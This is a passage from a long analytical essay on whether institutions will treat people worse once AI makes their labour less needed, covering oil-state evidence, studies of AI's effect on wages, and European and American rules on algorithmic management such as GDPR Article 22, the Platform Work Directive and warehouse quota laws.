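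AI can already do much desk work, as the 93% figure for code changes at Meta suggests. Drago and Laine expect manual work to keep some value until robots improve. Machines can't give a government consent because they have no vote, but they could provide the surveillance and armed drones that let it govern without consent.

### Needed and badly treated

Slave owners needed their slaves and still treated them badly. After plague killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, the surviving labourers were worth more to landowners. In England their wages rose, although Parliament tried to cap them, but in much of eastern Europe landowners spent the next few centuries tying peasants to the land. Being needed seems to help people who can refuse or leave, but it may only give others a reason to keep a tighter hold on people who can't.

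*Forging a New AGI Social Contract* makes a similar argument, though its author concedes in the discussion under the essay that feudalism and long periods of massive inequality complicate the story. *The Intelligence Curse* makes the argument more carefully, by considering how many people a state needs. Bronze was scarce, so a few chariot-riding warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Industrial states later needed educated workers in the same way. Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas also mattered, but think material incentives helped those ideas a great deal.

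### People who were never needed

If institutions treated people well only because they needed them, they would treat worst the people who produce nothing and never will. Severely disabled children who will never earn a wage are a better test of this than children in general, most of whom will work one day. American law has entitled these disabled children to a free public education since 1975, though the treasury gets none of the money back.

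Disabled people also won rights without any labour to withhold. In 1977 a group of them occupied a federal office building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination. They had public sympathy, allies who brought them food, and a law that Congress had already passed.

Pensioners have different protections. They vote in large numbers, have children who would be angry on their behalf, and benefit from the fact that nearly everyone expects to be old. But the money for their pensions comes largely from people who work. A disabled child may similarly depend on parents whom employers and representatives have to listen to. A defender of the dependence argument can therefore say that people without economic leverage have been protected by other people's leverage, and would lose that protection if AI made those other people unnecessary too.

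Economic usefulness explains part of how institutions treat people, but lacking it was most dangerous where independent courts and free elections had already been eliminated. In the worst case on record, Nazi Germany spent years telling the public what disabled people cost, and in 1939 it began to kill them. Protests by families and a sermon by the bishop of Münster, who warned that the same principle would condemn everyone who grew old, helped stop the gassings in 1941, though the killing continued by other means. Disabled people in neighbouring democracies were no more productive, but their governments didn't murder them.

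A lot depends on whether courts and elections would survive. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They would keep it in law, but a vote has no effect unless officials count it and soldiers refuse to help a government that ignores the result. Until now such a government has had to fear strikes and mutinies, and it would have less to fear if machines replaced the officials and soldiers. This part of the argument is hard to test because no state has ever been in that position.

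### What oil states show

The nearest comparison is *rentier states*, which live on income from a resource, usually oil, rather than on taxing what their citizens produce. Economists and political scientists use the term *resource curse* for the tendency of such countries to end up with worse government or slower growth. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. Oil brings in about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide a similar share of other governments' revenue, those governments would also depend less on their citizens' wages.

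Ross (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. The results conflict for countries that were already democracies. Some studies find that oil made them more stable, some find no such effect, and a few suggest that it stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers the rest.

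A minority of researchers think the resource curse is a statistical illusion. Many oil-rich autocracies are in the Middle East and North Africa, so the region's history may explain part of the pattern. Ross rejects the idea that bad government leads to more drilling, because investors avoid badly governed countries. But he also reports that oil is the only resource researchers have consistently linked to less democracy. If income that doesn't come from citizens were enough to cause the harm, copper should cause it too. Perhaps copper seldom brings in enough to fund a whole state. Ross knew of no carefully tested explanation for the difference.

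Even dictatorships with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and each had been governed by a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty.

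Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them and might win over the public, so they used schools and clinics to buy support. In a worldwide comparison, oil-rich countries that faced such a threat had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than those that did not. Separatist movements did not have this effect, nor did threats in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to give away.

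A ruler who doesn't need people's labour may still treat them well because he fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect anyone from a state with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. They also expect rulers to return to repression once the danger has passed. In Oman, however, child deaths kept falling for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s, which is some evidence against this second claim. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around.

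Some uses of the comparison are careless. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Oman's child mortality figures alone should have raised doubts.

The oil evidence shows that governments that were unaccountable before they had oil tend to stay that way, and that many neglect their people. It doesn't show that a working democracy stops caring for its citizens when its income changes, which Drago and Laine's argument requires. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine discuss Norway at length and conclude that few countries could copy it. A better reply is that oil replaces only a government's tax revenue, while AI could also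 replace the soldiers and clerks that an oil state still needs.

### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, disputes how far the process would go. If human labour becomes worthless, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. The notes argue that as long as AI does what its owners want, it is hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies would lose control. Power would therefore end up with a small group of people rather than with machines. The process would also be slow enough for people to understand it and respond.

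This is little comfort to most workers, patients and claimants. Even according to the notes, states would lose an incentive to put citizens' interests first once their labour had no value, and people who own no shares gain nothing from shareholders being human. The point about time is more useful, but only if people act while they still have some leverage. *Position* recommends that governments pass its tax early for this reason. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* instead proposes giving everyone access to AI. That would help people produce things but wouldn't guarantee that anybody needed to buy them.

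### Pay and bargaining power so far

The long-run argument is about a world in which AI can replace most workers. Today, employers still need the people who work beside AI, but they increasingly have an alternative. Daniel Keum, a business professor, gave Quartz (2026) an illustration, rather than data, of how this might affect pay at a law firm. A junior lawyer who could once demand 20% of what she billed now bills more but accepts 10%, because the firm can always mention AI if she asks for more.

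The most detailed data come from the United States. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) studies office-based industries, such as finance and information, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It ranks jobs by *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that language models can do or speed up, and compares jobs near the top (the 90th percentile) with jobs near the bottom (the 10th).

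By 2025 median hourly pay in the highly exposed jobs had fallen by 4.9% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. Starting pay for new positions fell by 10.8% by 2026. Junior staff, including those over 40, lost the most, about 7.5%. Senior staff had no clear loss.

The share of people in exposed jobs who went straight to another job also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, and they were no more likely to stop working. Normally, an employer who pays 1% less loses about 2.3% more employees. A firm that loses 16 of every 100 employees a year would lose about 18 if it paid 5% less. Azar and colleagues find that this response has weakened in highly exposed jobs since ChatGPT, so employers who underpay lose fewer people than they used to. They conclude that employers have gained power over wages.

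This is roughly what the dependence argument would predict at an early stage, but other evidence is mixed:

- Apollo, an investment firm, found that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in highly exposed occupations after 2023, again with no clear effect on employment, according to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026). Only 11 of its 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, as 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) points out.
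- Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that exposure went with slightly *higher* wages. Well-paid, educated people meet AI more often at work, however, so this says little about how their pay has changed.
- In Denmark, official records show no effect on earnings or hours two years on, and rule out a change of more than 2%. The American losses may have come too late for those records to capture, or Danish workers may be better protected.

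In a September 2026 report by 凤凰网科技, the economist Ben Zipperer gives a general caution that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other kinds of staff, whose pay then rises. Programmers would fall behind those staff even if their own pay hadn't fallen. In the same report, Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet of a marked effect on the wages of any industry or group, though he thinks AI is affecting entry-level jobs. Azar and colleagues' results seem to deserve more weight than these doubts suggest, because they compare jobs within the same firm and find that pay, job moves and the response to low pay all shift together.

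*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that firms' job postings grew more slowly where AI agents could do more of the work. This link was mainly with the use of the leading closed models, with little sign of it for models that anyone can download. Fewer openings would make it harder for people whose work agents can do to change employers.

Technology doesn't have to weaken everyone it affects, though. Over 40 years, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. The number of stock clerks rose by 175% and their wages fell by 13%. David Autor and Neil Thompson, who compared the two jobs, think it matters whether a machine takes over the expert part of a job or leaves it to people. The pickers at Sigma's warehouses, whom robots made easier to train, resemble the stock clerks.

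Employers can also gain from AI by having people work longer hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) finds that workers more exposed to AI work longer days, especially in competitive markets where workers have little power to keep what their extra productivity earns.

### What would count for or against

A fall in pay shows that workers have become less useful to firms, but not that firms respect them less. None of these wage studies measured whether firms also gave people less notice, fewer reasons for decisions, or a less fair hearing.

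Researchers could study companies that employ both analysts, whom AI could replace, and electricians, whom it couldn't. The argument would gain a lot of support if the analysts began to get shorter notice or lose more of their grievances than the electricians, but very little if only the analysts' pay fell.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. They would take a revenue mix like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway treats its people well, so the mix can show only that the incentive has changed. Workers received 52.8% of American business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, though decades of automation before AI probably account for much of the fall.

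Evidence about people who were already producing no economic output, such as disabled children and nursing-home residents, would be more informative. If spending on them and their rights of appeal do not decline in a country where wages supply a shrinking share of government revenue, something other than need is protecting them. If both decline there, and decline less where governments still rely on taxing wages, the dependence argument will look much stronger than it does now.

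## Whether the technology or its owners are responsible

The argument that institutions look after people only while they need them is about incentives, which owners and ministers would have whatever software they bought. Many critics of algorithmic management instead blame the software. If they are right, banning or redesigning it would help. But if a harsh employer would be just as harsh without it, workers need better employment law, a stronger union or a different employer.

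### Three explanations

One explanation is that the technology itself changes how people see one another. A supervisor who spends her days watching scan rates may slowly lose interest in the people who do the scanning. Konjen draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats software as an actor in an organisation, alongside managers, because software shapes managers' decisions. If this explanation is right, similar software should change the treatment of people in the same direction under very different owners, and even a kind employer should become less kind after installing it. The best evidence is experimental. TUM School of Management reports, for example, that the drop in people's willingness to help colleagues persisted when human managers used the algorithm to evaluate them.

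Alternatively, software may strengthen aims that managers and ministers already had. If so, the same program should lead to different treatment depending on who sets the targets, and the harm should grow with the number of people the program can reach. Robodebt fits this well. Australian officials had been following up about 20,000 mismatches a year between benefit and tax records, and at the scheme's height they began following up about that many every week.

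Deliveroo's software gave riders who missed booked shifts a worse choice of future shifts. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled this unlawful because it penalised riders who had been ill or on strike. The court noted that the company did make exceptions, for instance when its own app had failed. So the software could take into account why a rider had missed a shift, and Deliveroo had decided which reasons counted.

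Software may also only reveal how institutions already treated people. A program's favouritism leaves a log that a journalist or a court can request, while a foreman's leaves no trace. If so, earlier records, where they exist, should show the same pattern, and complaints should rise while treatment stays the same. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' biases only because it was testing Smart Check. But visibility can't explain Robodebt, because most people who got its letters would not have got one under the old system.

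All of these explanations could apply to the same institution. To find out how much each contributes, we need cases where the tool stays the same and something else differs.

### Similar tools in different hands

The clearest case is the Chinese medical-device company, where junk queries fell sharply after headquarters halved the quota. The software had not changed, so the managers' quota made the difference. Similarly, child-protection scores built by much the same method had different effects in different American counties.

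Warehouse robots are a looser comparison because the companies use different machines. Amazon's workers said the pace of work increased when robots arrived, while Sigma installed robots and did not change its productivity standards.

Amazon also operates under different laws in different countries. In France, its scanners report "idle time" only after ten minutes without a scan, according to the trade news site PPC Land. American workers estimate their threshold at two to five minutes. The picker described earlier had five gaps in her shift that counted as time off task under a three-minute threshold. The French idle-time measure would count only the 12-minute conveyor jam, although another measure covers the minutes around breaks and might count her late returns. Her rate would be just as low in either country. It isn't certain that French law is the reason for the longer threshold.

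Unions seem to matter as well. For *Disintegrating Democracy at Work* (2012), Virginia Doellgast compared call centres at German and American telephone companies, which used similar technology. German works councils used their legal say over monitoring to negotiate limits on how managers could use data about individual agents. American managers were freer to discipline agents using such data. When German companies moved calls to subcontractors that had weaker worker representation but were subject to the same national law, conditions there came to resemble those in the United States more closely.

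Delivery drivers are another example. The American parcel company UPS tracks its vans closely, but under its contract with the Teamsters union it can't dismiss a driver solely because of location data, unless the driver was dishonest. In 2023 UPS also agreed not to point cameras at its drivers. Amazon mostly uses contractors whose drivers have no union to deliver its parcels, and in 2021 it began putting driver-facing cameras in their vans. The Teamsters haven't stopped UPS from timing its drivers, but they have limited what the company can do with the results.

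None of these comparisons is an experiment, and companies with strong unions differ from others in many ways. Still, institutions with much the same tools treat people very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology determines treatment. The comparisons can't show that the tools have no effect, since every institution in them had the tool. If working under an algorithm makes people a little less generous, it could do so in both Germany and America, and comparing the two countries wouldn't reveal it.

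### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right covers decisions by simple programs as well as AI. It does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where an institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

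The largest penalty under this article came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud and blocked others, sometimes permanently, for low customer ratings. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the Board, and has appealed the fine.

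Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that had passed on the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

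Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number supports a different conclusion too. If a person had spent half an hour on each of those drivers, the reviews would have taken 63 hours, or less than two weeks' work for one employee. (Temporary suspensions would add to this, and Uber hasn't said how many there were.)

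Article 22 of the GDPR may change. EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position on a package that would amend the regulation, and they must negotiate the package with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, set out its main rules:

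- The law presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise.
- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they change these systems, and must give workers a private channel to talk to one another.

The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. But it takes effect through national laws, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had passed theirs by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Some others, such as Malta and Cyprus, already had laws covering part of it. *A window of opportunity at risk* points out that protection may differ even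 between countries that pass a law, because each decides what counts as control. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the occasion to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

The EU's AI Act applies to more than platforms. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, promoting, dismissing, monitoring and evaluating workers, allocating tasks by people's behaviour or traits, and deciding who gets essential public benefits, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires institutions that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before they start using the system, and institutions must tell anyone about whom it helps make a decision. A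 person seriously harmed by such a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024).

This comes close to a right to be given reasons, which is part of what this discussion calls standing. However, in July 2026 the EU delayed the rules for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

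The AI Act also has a gap, because it doesn't cover programs that merely carry out rules people have written. It wouldn't have covered Robodebt, a harmful policy that ran on arithmetic. The GDPR handles such cases better because it applies to automated decisions of any kind.

### Rules for warehouses

The French case against Amazon concerned what an employer may record. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company's French warehouse business €32 million. Among other things, it objected to Amazon using workers' scanners to record idle time of more than ten minutes, the moments before and after breaks, and any two items stowed within 1.25 seconds of each other, a measure Amazon called the "stow machine gun".

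Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that all three measures were lawful, as PPC Land reports. It thought ten minutes was long enough not to catch ordinary pauses. It accepted that the 1.25-second measure was there to find storage errors and didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed. (That measure would also catch the American stower who scanned ten copies of a book in a row to look fast.)

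But the court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had broken the law by keeping every quality and productivity measure for 31 days without showing why it needed each of them for so long. It cut the fine to €15 million. Amazon may still record a slow morning, but it needs a reason to keep that record for a month. This directly limits the company's view of its workers, but does less to change how they are treated on the day, when a manager can still ask about a gap in their work.

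American states have concentrated on quotas. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota and of the penalties for missing it. Employers can't enforce a quota that stops people from taking their breaks or using the toilet, and a worker who thinks a quota has done this can ask for her own speed records. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

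These laws address the British workers' complaint that they never learned how Amazon calculated their target, but whether the laws apply depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 each. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas because it compares workers with their peers. The distinction hardly matters to a picker who risks a warning if she falls behind the others.

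### Whether the rules change treatment

Requiring human review does not ensure that the review is careful. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The program may usually have been right, but counsellors also had little time, and some worried that they would have to justify a change to their superiors. The Cigna doctors accused of rejecting claims in batches would have satisfied a rule that a physician must sign.

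In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in dismissing several drivers for alleged fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. After these rulings, an institution can't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee click "approve".

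The AI Act's requirement that reviewers have competence and authority is aimed at the same problem, but the Act doesn't specify how much time they must have. It does require institutions to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Combined with the final decisions, these logs could show how often reviewers disagree with the software and perhaps how long they take. That could help identify reviewers who agree with the software thousands of times in a row and so may not be protecting anyone.

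Consultation has mixed results. Granulo and colleagues advise companies to involve employees in decisions about algorithmic management, and expect those employees to feel less objectified as a result. They mention the Chinese appliance maker Haier, where employees set their own benchmarks above a minimum that an algorithm calculates, and IBM, which tells staff that managers can override its algorithm's pay recommendations. Neither example tests whether involvement makes employees feel less objectified.

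Finland offers a better test, though not of software. In 1991 it gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared firms the law covered with firms it didn't. The right did not affect how many people quit, and it had at most small positive effects on job security, health and pay. Representation may do little without the power to refuse. German works councils have that power over monitoring systems, but Amsterdam's Participation Council could only object to Smart Check.

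Disclosure requirements can fail more simply, when employers don't comply or decide that the requirements don't apply to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so nobody can tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

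Appeals correct mistakes, but often too late. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. That means about 15 in every 100 workers lost access to their work over something the platform later cleared them of. These are workers' own reports, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey. A successful appeal restores a worker's account, but the rent may have come due in the meantime. If a person has to decide before the account is closed, as the Platform Work Directive requires, some of these workers would never lose access.

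It is too early to know whether the directive will work that way, but its uneven introduction allows the kind of comparison this debate lacks. Estonia has passed its law and neighbouring Latvia hasn't, so where the same app operates in both countries, researchers could compare how many couriers it suspends, what reasons it gives and how quickly it reinstates people. If suspensions and reasons changed in Estonia but not in Latvia, the law would explain much of the difference. If nothing changed, the companies may have added a reviewer who approves whatever the app decides.

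### The employers' case

Employers object that such rules cost money, and sometimes they do. Suppose a large platform suspends 10,000 accounts a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time employees. At €30 an hour, that is €75,000 a month, or €7.50 per suspension. A large company can afford this, and it is much less than a driver loses in a week without work. Smaller firms would also find it harder to meet the AI Act's documentation and monitoring duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes postponed the problem without fixing it.

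Safety is a better objection to reviewing every case in advance. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, or if an account is stolen, the platform should block the account at once and investigate afterwards. A sensible rule would let software impose a short suspension in an emergency and require a person to review it within hours. This lends some support to Uber's defence that its fraud suspensions were brief, although padding a fare with a detour is not really an emergency.

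The hardest objection to answer is that human review brings back the arbitrary judgement that software was supposed to replace. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that gave managers a test score for each job applicant. Managers who more often overrode the scores hired employees who left sooner, which suggests that they were following bias or mistaken hunches more than private knowledge. Kentucky law encouraged judges to release low- and medium-risk defendants without cash bail. The economist Alex Albright found that judges departed from this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. But overrides can also reduce bias, as they did in Allegheny County.

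If a law let every supervisor waive a score without giving reasons, supervisors might use that power mostly to favor their friends. Workers know this problem well. Some of Amazon's Polish staff preferred being managed by a work rate to being managed by a boss, and the Alibaba pickers thought a list was fairer when it came from a machine.

The European rules require a person to take responsibility for serious decisions and, in many cases, to give reasons. They mostly don't require institutions to abandon scores or to let anyone override them at will. An agency could get much of the consistency it wants by letting software approve straightforward claims on its own and keeping human reviewers for refusals, where a mistake harms the claimant most. The agency would pay some claims that it should have refused, and ministers who bought the software to catch fraud would probably object.
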